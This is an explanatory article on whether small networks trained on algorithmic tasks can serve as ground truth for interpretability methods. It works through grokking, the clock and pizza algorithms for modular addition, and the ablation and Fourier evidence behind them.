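# Small networks trained on algorithmic tasks as ground truth for interpretability

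## What does it mean to use a small trained network as ground truth?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain how neural networks compute their outputs. A neural network performs a long series of simple arithmetic operations. Training sets the constants in that arithmetic, called weights, through many small automatic corrections, and nobody writes down the resulting procedure. Researchers have built many methods for recovering the procedure from the network's weights and the intermediate values it computes, and they need a way to tell which ones work.

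One way to test interpretability methods is to try them on small networks whose workings people already understand. The best-studied examples perform exactly specified tasks, such as adding numbers around a clock face, multiplying elements of a mathematical group, or picking out the legal moves in the board game Othello. "Ground truth" here means the independently established answer that researchers score an interpretability finding against. A small trained network may not be able to supply one, because training produces a network that does the task but no explanation of how it does it.

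### Why a method needs a known answer

Suppose a method identifies a circuit, a set of components and connections that supposedly work together to produce some behaviour. Counting the method's mistakes requires knowing the correct circuit, which nobody knows for a large language model. Researchers usually test a circuit by changing something inside the network and seeing whether the circuit predicts the effect. There are several competing versions of this test, and Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that finding out which of them distinguish true circuits from false ones also requires networks with known circuits.

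A well-known experiment from outside the field shows how clean results can be misread. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I, which engineers understand at every level. In a simulation, they removed its 3,510 transistors one at a time and checked whether three video games would still start. Of these removals, 1,565 made no difference, 1,560 stopped all three games, and some stopped only one. The transistors that mattered for only one game belong to simple general-purpose parts such as adders, but a researcher without the circuit diagram might conclude that the chip has a "Donkey Kong transistor". Only someone who knows how the chip works can tell that this natural reading is wrong.

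Interpretability methods for neural networks have had similar trouble. *Position* (2026), a position paper on the study of training, cites earlier work in which two methods gave plausible interpretations of networks whose weights were still random. The methods were saliency maps, which highlight influential parts of an input, and sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into many rarely active pieces.

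A method's agreement with the network's behaviour also can't show that the method has found the right mechanism. One common score replaces the signals outside a proposed circuit and measures how closely the output matches the full network's. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, checked this score on pairs of candidate circuits from four discovery methods. The candidate that behaved worse got the better score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. They attribute this to the replaced signals, which also change the conditions in which the remaining parts run.

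### Planting a mechanism or finding one

Researchers can get a network with a known mechanism in two ways. The first is to build the mechanism in, either by compiling a program directly into weights, as the tool Tracr does, or by constraining training so that chosen components must play chosen roles, as in the InterpBench benchmark. The second is to train a network in the ordinary way on a simple task and then work out what it learned.

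Each approach has a drawback that the other avoids. With ordinary training, researchers know what task they set but not which algorithm the network learned, so the "known" answer depends on somebody's analysis, often made with the same kind of tools as those under test. Planting an algorithm removes that doubt, but a network forced to follow a prescribed algorithm may not resemble one that learned its own, and a method that does well on it may do badly elsewhere. Both the chosen algorithm and the way of installing it can be unrealistic.

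Some evidence supports the worry about realism. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained 61 small language models to show harmless quirks, such as repeating false facts about baking cakes or mentioning submarines whenever the military came up. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that different versions of a quirk appeared about equally often. Detection tools still did much better on some versions than on others. Quirks blended into the model's original training data were often harder to find than quirks added at the end. These quirks are planted behaviours, which provide less ground truth than planted circuits, but the same problem seems likely to affect circuits.

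Both kinds of network can still be useful, but a higher score on them is weaker evidence than a higher score on an ordinary test of ability, where the right answers are not in dispute. Networks trained in the ordinary way are at least produced in a realistic way, but somebody has to establish the right answer for them.

### The parts of a small network

Most of these networks are small transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, or simpler relatives. For example, one might take the three symbols "a", "b" and "=" as input. An embedding turns each symbol into a list of perhaps 128 numbers, which training adjusts. Attention then moves information between positions, so the "=" position can receive a weighted mixture of information from the "a" and "b" positions.

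The next part is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which is a layer of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results to get its pre-activation. It then applies a simple nonlinear function, usually ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The last step produces a logit, or score, for every possible answer. The network's answer is the one with the highest logit, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses "mechanism" for the organisation of these internal values and operations that produces a behaviour.

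A toy example with one number as input shows why the mechanism is a separate matter from the behaviour. Network A has two neurons and outputs

ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

For x = 3 the neurons hold 3 and 0, and for x = −5 they hold 0 and 5, so the output is always the absolute value of x. Network B has one neuron and a direct connection from the input, and outputs

2·ReLU(x) − x.

This too is the absolute value of x, for every x. No amount of testing inputs against outputs can tell A from B.

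Ablating a component, which means removing its contribution (for instance by setting it to zero), can distinguish the two networks. With x = 3, ablating the neuron ReLU(x) makes network A output 0 and network B output −3. Ablation is a crude form of causal intervention, which means changing something inside a network and checking whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. A more precise form copies a value from one run into another. For example, if network A is running on x = 3 and we replace its second neuron's value with 5, the value it has at x = −5, the explanation correctly predicts an output of 8.

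A probe, which is a simple classifier trained to read some quantity from a network's internal values, gives weaker evidence. In both toy networks, a probe could easily detect whether x is positive, since ReLU(x) is above zero exactly when x is. This would show that the information is present, but researchers would need interventions to test whether later steps depend on it.

### The tasks

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number, the modulus. With modulus 7, 5 + 4 gives 2. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) compares this to moving around a seven-hour clock, and contrasts the full table of p² sums for modulus p with the single short rule that generates it. A network can get its training examples right by memorizing them or by finding the rule, but only the rule gives the right answers for the rest of the table.

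The numbers 0 to 6 form a group under this operation. A group is a set with a way of combining any two elements into another element of the set. Longer products must give the same result however they are bracketed, one element must leave every element it is combined with unchanged, and every element must have an inverse that undoes it. The order in which elements are combined can affect the result, as it does for some pairs in S5, the group of all 120 rearrangements of five objects.

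A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group. Under addition with modulus 6, the numbers 0, 2 and 4 form a subgroup, since adding any two of them gives 0, 2 or 4. Adding 1 to each gives 1, 3 and 5, which is a coset, one of the equal-sized blocks into which a subgroup divides the group. When the modulus is prime, the only subgroups are 0 alone and the whole group, which is one reason modular addition and S5 make different test cases.

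Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) popularized tasks of this kind in *Grokking*. They trained small transformers on tables for twelve operations, most of them modulo 97 and three on S5, and hid part of each table. They gave every element its own arbitrary symbol, with no digits or hint that 3 comes after 2, so the network had to learn any structure from the examples.

Some tasks with different names are the same task to a network that receives only arbitrary symbols. For example, multiplication of nonzero numbers modulo 7 is addition modulo 6 with different labels. The powers of 3 modulo 7, starting from 3^0, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and then repeat, so multiplying two nonzero numbers amounts to adding their exponents modulo 6.

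The first attraction of these tasks is that researchers can list every input. Addition modulo 97, for example, has 9,409 sums. Researchers usually list all valid pairs, train on a random half and test on the rest, as *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) also does, so accuracy on unseen inputs is an exact count, not a sample estimate. The mathematics is also old and well understood, which gives researchers candidate mechanisms and a vocabulary for describing what they find. When Power and colleagues plotted the output weights of a network trained on S5, they saw clusters of rearrangements, which group theory let them identify as cosets of a ten-element subgroup.

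Training is also easy to repeat. The networks of Power and colleagues had two layers and about 400,000 weights, not counting the embeddings, and could be trained on one graphics processor. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists requirements for a good shared test network, including low cost, a replicable training process and several copies from different random seeds (the starting numbers that fix a run's random choices). Small networks trained on algorithmic tasks meet these requirements easily, but they do much worse on another, being representative of a broad range of systems.

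It matters to train the same design more than once because results can differ between runs. Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026), in *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, carried out 960 runs on modular arithmetic. In one experiment they trained the same one-layer design 25 times, varying only the random seed and the split between training and test sums. Within 50,000 passes through the training data, eight of the 25 networks exceeded 95% accuracy on unseen sums, so a single run could have suggested either that the design generalizes in that time or that it doesn't.

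### Grokking

In such runs, a network often gets its training examples right while doing little better than chance on the others, and only much later begins to get the others right. Power and colleagues named this grokking. In their best-known example, division modulo 97 with half the table used for training, accuracy on the training half was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the hidden half barely improved until about 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to catch up. *From Approximation to Emergence* measures the delay as the ratio of the two halves' learning times, which is roughly a thousand here.

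Power and colleagues switched off weight decay for that run to emphasise how late generalisation can come. Weight decay is a routine adjustment that keeps pulling weights towards zero, and it makes generalisation much easier on these tasks. They found that long delays were typical when the training set was close to the smallest that allowed any generalisation. With more data, the two accuracy curves ran closer together. On one operation, x³ + xy² + y with modulus 97, networks never generalised in the training time allowed, even with 95% of the table for training.

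Grokking also occurs on other kinds of tasks, and it doesn't always occur on algorithmic ones. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (*Omnigrok*, 2022) produced it on images, language and molecules, and removed it from algorithmic tasks. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (*Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, 2023) found it in linear regression and other models besides neural networks. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026), all 20 runs on modular multiplication grokked, but on sparse parity (whether a few chosen bits contain an odd number of ones) training and test accuracy rose together.

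One network passes through at least two states that look alike on the training data, which is useful for interpretability. Early on it has memorised the training sums, and later it has learned something that works on sums it never saw. An explanation of the finished network should therefore fail on the early one. The later state may not last. All 25 of the two-layer networks of ordinary design that Hampton and colleagues trained exceeded 95% accuracy on unseen sums, but 22 later fell back to 95% or below at least once. A description of a mechanism therefore has to specify the point in training as well as the network.

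### The rule, the variables and the mechanism

"Ground truth" can refer to three different things in this work, and people do not always keep them apart.

Task ground truth is the rule the researchers set, such as a + b mod p. They know it exactly because they wrote it. They can use it to check whether an output is correct, but not to determine how the network computed that output.

A task can also define variables that appear in neither the input nor the output. In Othello, the list of moves so far determines whether each of the 64 squares is empty, black or white. If a network receives only this list, a researcher can still compute the board without error and compare it with what a probe reads out. That the network represents the board is a hypothesis. Similarly, in modular addition, the task determines whether a + b reached the modulus and had to wrap round, but a network might add perfectly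 without representing this.

Mechanism ground truth is the established account of how one particular trained network computes its outputs. Zach Furman, in 2026 forum comments on deep learning as a search for programs, distinguishes a network's parameters, the effective program they implement, and the function that program computes. Two networks can compute the same function with different programs, and further training can then change them in different ways. The task's rule determines at most the function, so researchers have to discover the program. They may have to do this separately for each network, because networks trained on the same sums have been found to use different algorithms (the standard example is "clock" and "pizza").

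A discovery of this kind may not qualify as ground truth. Barez and colleagues list toy models with known mechanisms among the promising benchmarks for the field, but in the same passage they leave open whether mechanistic explanations have an objective ground truth. A more modest use of the term seems defensible, in which an account that has passed enough independent tests can serve as a standard for judging new methods, as long as it stays open to revision. The practical difficulty is that when a new method's result conflicts with the accepted account, either could be wrong, and finding out which means going back to the network and testing them against each other.

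## How was the first modular-addition network reverse-engineered?

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, by Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), is the most influential account of a network trained on modular addition. They trained a small transformer to add modulo 113 and worked out which algorithm it had learned. Much of the analysis first appeared in August 2022 in a long forum post, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, in which Nanda and Lieberum are sometimes franker about what they could not explain.

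The network has one layer, with embeddings of 128 numbers, four attention heads (parallel copies of the attention step, each with its own weights) and an MLP of 512 ReLU neurons. It gives its answer at the "=" position. With modulus 113, there are 12,769 possible sums. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of these, about 3,800, for 40,000 epochs (passes through the training data) with strong weight decay. It soon got all the training sums right, and after about 10,000 epochs it also got nearly all the others right.

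### The proposed algorithm

For a frequency k, the embedding places the number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, by storing the coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa). It does the same for b.

To add the numbers, the network has to add the angles, and two school identities show how to do that with coordinates:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

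Every term on the right multiplies a function of a by a function of b. Weights alone can only scale and add numbers, so the products must come from the attention step or the MLP.

The output weights then compare the combined angle with the angle of every possible answer c:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

This step is easy for a network because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers for each c and can be stored in the weights. The result reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. The logit for c is a weighted sum of these cosines over several frequencies.

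For 60 + 70 with k = 14, we can measure angles in 113ths of a full turn. The angle for 60 is 14 × 60 = 840, which is 49 after removing whole turns, and the angle for 70 is 76. They add up to 125, or 12 after removing another whole turn. The number whose angle is 12 is 17, which is 130 − 113. The network doesn't need a separate step to reduce the sum modulo 113, because a full turn leaves a point where it was.

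Nanda and colleagues called this Fourier multiplication. It is now better known as the clock algorithm, a name from *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which found an alternative algorithm in similar networks.

### Why the network uses several frequencies

In principle one frequency is enough, since only the right answer gives a cosine of exactly 1, but some wrong answers come very close. With k = 14, numbers that differ by 8 are next to each other on the circle, so an answer that is off by 8 gets a cosine of 0.998. Other frequencies put different numbers next to each other. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies. The table gives the cosine for each one when the answer is right, off by 8 and off by 16.

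| Error in the answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 8 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |
| 16 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.59 |

If all five frequencies count equally, the highest-scoring wrong answers are off by 16 in either direction, and they score 2.41 less than the right answer. With k = 14 alone, the margin is about 0.0015. The margin matters because the probabilities depend on differences between logits. For the right answer to be about 150 times as probable as the next most probable one, its logit has to be higher by 5. The network could get there by roughly doubling the five-frequency sum, but it would have to multiply the single cosine by more than 3,000, which would take very large weights, and weight decay discourages those.

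### The evidence

Nanda and colleagues began by applying a Fourier transform to the embedding. The transform splits a list of numbers into waves of different frequencies, and for 113 numbers there are 56 possible frequencies. If the network had ignored the circular order of the numbers, the embedding would have contained all 56 in similar amounts. Only six stood out, and later parts of the network made significant use of five of them, the "key frequencies" in the table above. The logits, as functions of a and b, could have contained 12,769 combinations of waves, but only 20 were of significant size, four for each key frequency.

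These regular patterns show that the network uses waves, but a different algorithm could use them too. The output weights provide a more specific test. Ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency, reproduce the whole map from neurons to logits to within 0.55% of its size. A weighted sum of the neurons' activations determines how much each pattern contributes to the logits. If the proposed algorithm is right, each sum should be a multiple of cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)), and a single term of that form explained between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance in each of the ten. For k = 41, the fitted cosine sum was 44.8 cos(wa)cos(wb) − 44.8 sin(wa)sin(wb), whose equal and opposite coefficients match the identity for cos(w(a+b)).

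A formula with only five adjustable coefficients also explained 95% of the variance in the network's roughly 1.4 million logits, one for each combination of a, b and c.

For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula made of sines, cosines and their products at a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance in the neuron's activation. These neurons therefore fall into groups by frequency, and the output weights of each group contain only that group's frequency.

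A good fit can still miss something that affects the network's output, so Nanda and colleagues also replaced or removed parts of the computation and measured the loss. This penalty is close to zero when the network gives nearly all the probability to the right answer, and 4.7 when it spreads the probability evenly over all 113 answers.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their fitted formulas | 0.00000025 |
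| Keep only the cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) parts of the neurons | 0.00000006 |
| Remove all but the key frequencies from the logits | 0.00000007 |
| Remove the ten patterns that the output weights read | 5.27 |

Removing any one of the key frequencies from the logits also raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm.

This is strong evidence that the network depends on the proposed computation and little else, but it doesn't show that the description is complete. Where a simplified version does better than the real network, the real one must be doing something the algorithm leaves out, even if that is only leftover noise. The analysis also ignores a connection that carries information around the MLP. Deleting that connection left accuracy unchanged but raised the loss to between three and four times its original value. The loss was still tiny, so the account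 explains the network's accuracy very well, but its confidence in its answers less well.

Four more networks, trained from other random seeds, passed the same tests. Each used three or four key frequencies, which differed from network to network. Nanda and colleagues also varied the modulus, the number of layers and the amount of training data, and concluded that every network that was trained with weight decay and generalised had learned some version of the algorithm. In one network trained on 80% of the sums, though, the cosine formula explained only 63.9% of the variance in the logits.

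Researchers have since found related computations in different settings. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) applied the same Fourier analysis to an image-generating model that does modular addition with pictures, and recovered the same identities. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) changed the learning rule and found the same periodic computation in circuits that ranged from a few neurons to nearly the whole network. According to *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026), earlier work does not fully explain why training produces sines and cosines.

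### How the network multiplies

The weakest part of the account is the middle step. Nanda and colleagues could read the embedding and output weights directly and test by intervention whether the network depended on the key frequencies. They knew the products were present after the MLP because formulas containing products fitted the neurons. Such a fit describes the MLP's output but does not explain how the MLP computes it.

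They did explain part of the multiplication, which happens in the attention heads. Each head mixes information from the "a" and "b" positions in proportions that also depend on a and b, so it multiplies one input-dependent quantity by another. In this network, the share of attention that each head gave to "a" was close to one half plus a wave in a minus the same wave in b. Two heads formed products this way, one for frequency 35 and the other for frequency 52. In the other two, the varying parts cancelled out, so together they only made the embedding's waves larger. Attention normally uses a curved function to keep the shares between 0 and 1. Replacing that function with a straight line slightly improved the loss, which supports this reading.

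That leaves the MLP to form the products for the other three frequencies. Nanda and Lieberum called the details "highly convoluted" and were surprised that ReLU could do the job. They gave a numerical example of how it might:

ReLU(0.5 + cos(wa) + cos(wb)) ≈ 0.71 + 0.695 cos(wa) + 0.695 cos(wb) + 0.43 cos(wa)cos(wb)

Because ReLU is nonlinear, applying it to the sum cos(wa) + cos(wb) introduces a product of the two cosines. Squaring shows this effect more clearly. The square of the sum contains 2cos(wa)cos(wb), which equals cos(w(a+b)) + cos(w(a−b)). The network needs the first of these terms, but the product also yields the second.

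Both terms appear in real neurons. The fitted formula for one neuron in the forum post includes −10 cos(wa)cos(wb) + 38 sin(wa)sin(wb), with k = 42. This equals −24 cos(w(a+b)) + 14 cos(w(a−b)), so the neuron carries considerable information about the difference between a and b, which is useless for the task. The output weights have to combine many neurons so that the a−b terms cancel and the a+b terms remain.

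He, Wang and colleagues later tested the role of the bend directly in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026). They trained a network with no attention, only an MLP with ReLU, on all sums with modulus 23, then swapped ReLU for other functions without changing any weights. Accuracy stayed at 100% with the absolute value or the square, but fell to about 4%, the same as guessing, with a straight line or a cube. ReLU(x) is half of x plus half of the absolute value of x, and the experiment indicates that only the absolute-value term matters. This is good evidence about how ReLU forms products in an MLP, although the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied splits this computation between the MLP and attention.

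Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, criticize the 2023 account for describing the MLP's inputs and outputs but leaving the step between them as a black box. They then explain that step for networks with fixed attention. Nanda and Lieberum themselves listed other unresolved questions, including why a group of neurons was always active and belonged to no particular frequency.

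### Restricted loss and excluded loss

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, they devised two measures to look for it earlier in training, when the network still got almost every unseen sum wrong.

Restricted loss is computed from only the parts of the logits that the algorithm uses, which are a constant and the waves in a + b at the five key frequencies. If it is low while the ordinary test loss is high, the network already contains a working version of the algorithm, but the other parts of the logits outweigh its output.

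Excluded loss instead deletes the key frequencies, keeps the rest, and measures the loss on the training sums. Memorised answers should be spread over all frequencies, so deleting the key ones should do them little damage but ruin answers computed by the algorithm. A rising excluded loss therefore suggests that the network is relying less on memory and more on the algorithm, even for sums it has already memorised.

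These measures and the size of the weights divide training into three phases. Up to about epoch 1,400, the network memorised, and both the training loss and the excluded loss fell. In the next phase, which Nanda and colleagues call circuit formation, training and test loss barely moved until about epoch 9,400, but excluded loss rose, restricted loss began to fall and the weights shrank. The test loss dropped suddenly only in the cleanup phase, up to about epoch 14,000, when the weights also shrank sharply and the embedding became much sparser in frequencies.

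So the sudden improvement came after most of the algorithm was already in place, when the network lost what it had memorised. This rules out the idea that the network finds the solution by a random search. Weight decay seems to drive the process. Without it or another form of regularisation, these networks never generalised, and excluded loss never rose. Vimal Thilak and colleagues had reported grokking without weight decay in 2022, and Nanda and colleagues speculate that instabilities in those training runs had a similar effect.

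Researchers need the key frequencies to compute either measure, and these come from the finished network, so the measures are better for explaining a transition afterwards than for predicting one. Nanda and colleagues say they could not predict when the transition would happen. Excluded loss, as Nanda and Lieberum first computed it, also had a technical flaw because they fitted its coefficients on all the sums, including the test sums. They thought that fitting on the training sums alone would probably be enough. Restricted loss and the growing sparsity of the weights support the same account.

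### Square waves, and an algorithm hidden in failing networks

In March 2026, Swaroop questioned two parts of this picture in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, the shape of the waves and when the algorithm appears. Each network in the study was an MLP with 256 ReLU neurons and no attention, trained on 30% of the sums modulo 97. Most results come from 15 random seeds.

Swaroop found that each neuron's input weights followed approximately a square wave as a runs from 0 to 96. They mostly jumped between one high and one low value, with intermediate values only near the jumps, whereas sines and cosines would have risen and fallen smoothly. Other features matched the older account. In every neuron with a clear rhythm, the weights for a, for b and for the output shared one frequency, and the output phase (how far the wave is shifted along) was the sum of the two input phases. This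 is expected from the identities above, because multiplying a wave in a by a wave in b gives a wave in a + b whose shift is the sum of their shifts.

Networks may learn this shape because it works slightly better with ReLU. Swaroop built networks by hand from ideal waves. With 64 neurons, those with square input waves averaged 44% accuracy, compared with 37% for those with cosines. Cosines did better when a squaring function replaced ReLU. However, the weights found by He and colleagues, who also used ReLU, matched cosines almost perfectly. Their set-up differed in several ways, including a much smaller modulus and training on every sum, and it isn't clear which difference is responsible. The shape of the wave therefore seems to depend on the details of training, while the shared frequencies and the phase rule are more stable.

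Swaroop's other, more surprising experiment reduces each neuron to one frequency and three phases, then builds a new network from ideal waves with those values. The table compares the trained networks on unseen sums with rebuilt ones that use square waves for the input weights and cosines for the output weights. "Memorisation" is the point at which a network first reaches 99% accuracy on its training data.

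| Training labels | Point in training | Trained network | Rebuilt network |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | Memorisation | 0.0% | 85.2% |
| All correct | End | 99.98% | 99.9% |
| 30% wrong | Memorisation | 0.1% | 67.6% |
| 30% wrong | End | 0.40% | 95.8% |

The best-known result, in the last row, comes from networks trained with 30% of their labels deliberately wrong. These networks never learned to generalise, yet their weights contained enough of the right algorithm to rebuild a network that gets 95.8% of unseen sums right. Applying the same procedure to random weights gives about 1%, which is chance level, so the procedure does not create the answer by itself.

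The first row matters more for the history of grokking because it concerns ordinary networks before they grok, but it also needs more caution. At memorisation, no ReLU neuron in the three runs that Swaroop examined in most detail had a clear rhythm by the study's own measure, and only 16% of neurons had the same strongest frequency in all three sets of weights. That is far more than chance would produce, so the weights do contain a trace of the algorithm. But the rebuilding procedure gives every neuron a single shared frequency, including the 84% that had none, and makes all the waves equally strong. When Swaroop kept the learned wave heights and offsets, accuracy fell from 85% to 55%. Like a probe, the procedure shows that the weights contain information about the algorithm, but not that the network's answers at that stage depend on it.

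With that qualification, the results suggest that the circuit starts forming earlier. Nanda and colleagues placed circuit formation after memorisation, because only then did the algorithm start to show in the network's outputs. In Swaroop's networks, the weights already contained a faint version of the algorithm when memorisation was complete. The two findings are compatible because one concerns outputs and the other weights, although they come from different architectures. In their own runs with held-out sums, He and colleagues report something similar. Waves of many frequencies grew in each neuron during memorisation, and weight decay later pruned all but the strongest. Nanda and Lieberum mention a hint of an even earlier start. Eric Michaud had found that, before any training, the embedding already looked roughly circular when viewed along the directions that ended up mattering.

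The networks with wrong labels show, as the 2023 account could not, that forming the algorithm is not enough for a network to generalise. Their weights came to contain a recoverable algorithm, but they kept giving wrong answers to new sums until training stopped. The algorithm also has to become strong enough, relative to what the network has memorised, to determine the answer.

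## Why do networks trained on the same sums compute them in different ways?

In the transformer that Nanda and colleagues took apart, attention did part of the multiplication that the clock algorithm needs. In June 2023, Zhong and colleagues reported what happens when attention cannot multiply. They trained two versions of a one-layer transformer to add modulo 59. Model B had ordinary attention. In Model A they held the attention constant, so this step could only add the two embeddings together. Both models learned to add perfectly, but Model B used the clock algorithm, while Model A used one that nobody had described before, which Zhong and colleagues named the pizza algorithm. (They accidentally swap the two models in one sentence of their paper.)

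### Adding 8 and 6 in two ways

On a twelve-hour dial, 8 + 6 makes 2. With frequency 1, each hour takes up 30° of the circle, so 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. The clock algorithm adds these angles to get 420°. Subtracting a full turn leaves 60°, the position of 2.

The pizza algorithm starts from the same two points but averages them. The coordinates of 8 are (−0.5, −0.866) and those of 6 are (−1, 0), so their midpoint is (−0.75, −0.433). This lies inside the circle, 0.866 from the centre at an angle of 210°. Doubling that angle gives 420°, which is the same as 60°, so the answer is again 2.

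The doubling is necessary because pairs with the same sum can have midpoints on opposite sides of the centre. The points for 11 + 3, which also makes 2, are at 330° and 90°. Their midpoint lies in the direction 30°, opposite 210°, and doubling either direction gives 60°. All the pairs that make 2 have midpoints on one line through the centre, and every other answer has its own line. The points closer to one line than to any other form two opposite slices of the circle, which is where the name comes from.

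Both algorithms then score every candidate answer c by how close its position is to the angle they have found. With w = 2πk/p as before, one circle contributes these logits:

Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor in the pizza formula is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, which is 0.866 for 8 and 6. It is the same for every c, so it does not change which answer scores highest. But a smaller factor brings the logits closer together, so noise from elsewhere in the network can change the answer more easily.

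### Why the pizza algorithm needs no multiplication

The clock algorithm has to multiply a wave in a by a wave in b, which ordinary attention can do. The pizza algorithm only has to average the two embeddings, and constant attention does that automatically. Another school identity gives the first coordinate of the midpoint:

(cos(wa) + cos(wb))/2 = cos(w(a−b)/2) · cos(w(a+b)/2)

The same holds for the sines. Averaging therefore produces a wave in a + b without the network multiplying anything, but the wave has half the required angle and is scaled by a factor that depends on a − b.

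Doubling the angle requires a nonlinear step, and absolute values are enough, because

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

The two sides are equal at every multiple of 45° and never differ by more than about 0.17. Two ReLU neurons are enough to compute an absolute value, as in the earlier toy example.

For 8 + 6, the midpoint is (−0.75, −0.433), and subtracting the absolute values of its coordinates gives 0.75 − 0.433 = 0.317. This approximates the cosine of twice the midpoint's angle, multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre. Turning the axes by 45° and repeating the calculation gives 0.612 for the sine. The point (0.317, 0.612) is at 63°, which is 3° from the correct answer but closer to 2 than to any other hour.

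Real networks use many more neurons than this. Zhong and colleagues examined one in detail, a relative of Model A with two layers of ReLU neurons and no attention. Forty-four of its neurons served its largest circle, and their combined effect on one output coordinate closely followed a cosine of twice the midpoint's angle. The second layer of ReLUs was unnecessary, since removing it left accuracy at 100% and slightly improved the loss.

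Yip and colleagues later explained why so many neurons together double the angle so accurately. Each neuron responds to how far the midpoint extends in one direction, φ, and its output weights form a wave whose phase is 2φ. The neurons' directions are spread fairly evenly around the circle. With infinitely many neurons, the sum of their contributions would be an integral that equals exactly two thirds of cos(w(a+b−c)), before scaling by the midpoint's distance from the centre. The real neurons approximate this integral as thin rectangles approximate the area under a curve. Yip and colleagues found the same pattern in 150 other constant-attention transformers.

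### Pairs that cancel out

The pizza algorithm fails when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. On the twelve-hour dial, 1 is at 30° and 7 is at 210°, so their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre. The right answers are 8 and 10, but the algorithm can't distinguish the two sums because their midpoints are the same, and every logit is zero in both cases.

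Because 59 is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite on a circle when the modulus is 59, but some come close. Model A's three main circles had frequencies 17, 3 and 44. At frequency 17, two numbers that differ by 26 are almost opposite, and their midpoint is 0.03 from the centre. At frequencies 3 and 44, the same pair's midpoint is 0.53 and 0.34 from the centre, so those circles still help to distinguish the right answer. If the three circles count equally, the right answer scores 0.90 and the best wrong answer 0.82. That margin is enough to get the sum right, but it is much smaller than when a and b are equal, where the scores are 3.00 and 1.94.

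Model A also had a second kind of protection. Each main circle had a companion with twice its frequency, and the output weights read the companion's midpoint with a minus sign:

−cos(w(a−b)) · cos(w(a+b−c))

Here w belongs to the main circle. On the dial, doubling the frequency puts 1 and 7 on the same spot, 60°, so their midpoint is as far from the centre as possible. The minus sign flips the midpoint to 240°, the position of the right answer, 8. When a and b are equal, the companion supports the wrong answer, but the main circle is at its strongest and can outweigh it.

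The companions seem to matter most early in training. In a constant-attention network trained for 600 epochs, Zhong and colleagues found that removing a companion circle lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%. Removing all three from the finished Model A lowered accuracy only to 99.7%. They suggest that the companions form to compensate where the main circles are weak, and that weight decay then makes them less important. But Yip and colleagues found that the companions still affect the logits of trained networks. The companions add to the score exactly where the main circle is weak, which makes the score depend less on a − b. As a result, a pizza network's logits look more like a clock's than the simple formula predicts.

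### How to tell which algorithm a network uses

Zhong and colleagues turned the differences between the two formulas into measurements that a computer can make automatically.

| Measurement | Model A (pizza) | Model B (clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetry | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

The gradient of a logit with respect to an embedding gives how fast the logit changes as each number in the embedding increases. Gradient symmetry is the cosine similarity between the gradients for a's embedding and b's, averaged over a sample of 100 combinations of a, b and c. Cosine similarity is 1 when two gradients point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In the pizza algorithm, only the sum of the two embeddings matters, so the gradients match. In the clock algorithm, the effect of changing either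 embedding depends on the other, so the gradients generally differ.

Model A's high score is good evidence against the clock algorithm but weak evidence for the pizza algorithm, because constant attention adds the two embeddings whatever the later layers do with the sum. Almost any algorithm in Model A would therefore have nearly symmetric gradients. For a single circle, the clock formula implies a cosine similarity of cos(w(a−b)) between the gradients, which averages to zero over all pairs. Model B's 33% is well above that, so Model B may not be a pure clock.

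Distance irrelevance tests the pizza formula more directly. It is the typical variation in the correct answer's logit among input pairs with the same difference a − b, divided by the logit's variation over all pairs. A result near 0 means the difference almost determines the logit, as the pizza formula predicts, and a result near 1 means the difference has little influence. Zhong and colleagues treat this as the deciding measurement for the pizza algorithm and use gradient symmetry to rule out the clock algorithm. They give typical ranges of 0 to 0.4 for pizzas and 0.4 to 1 for clocks.

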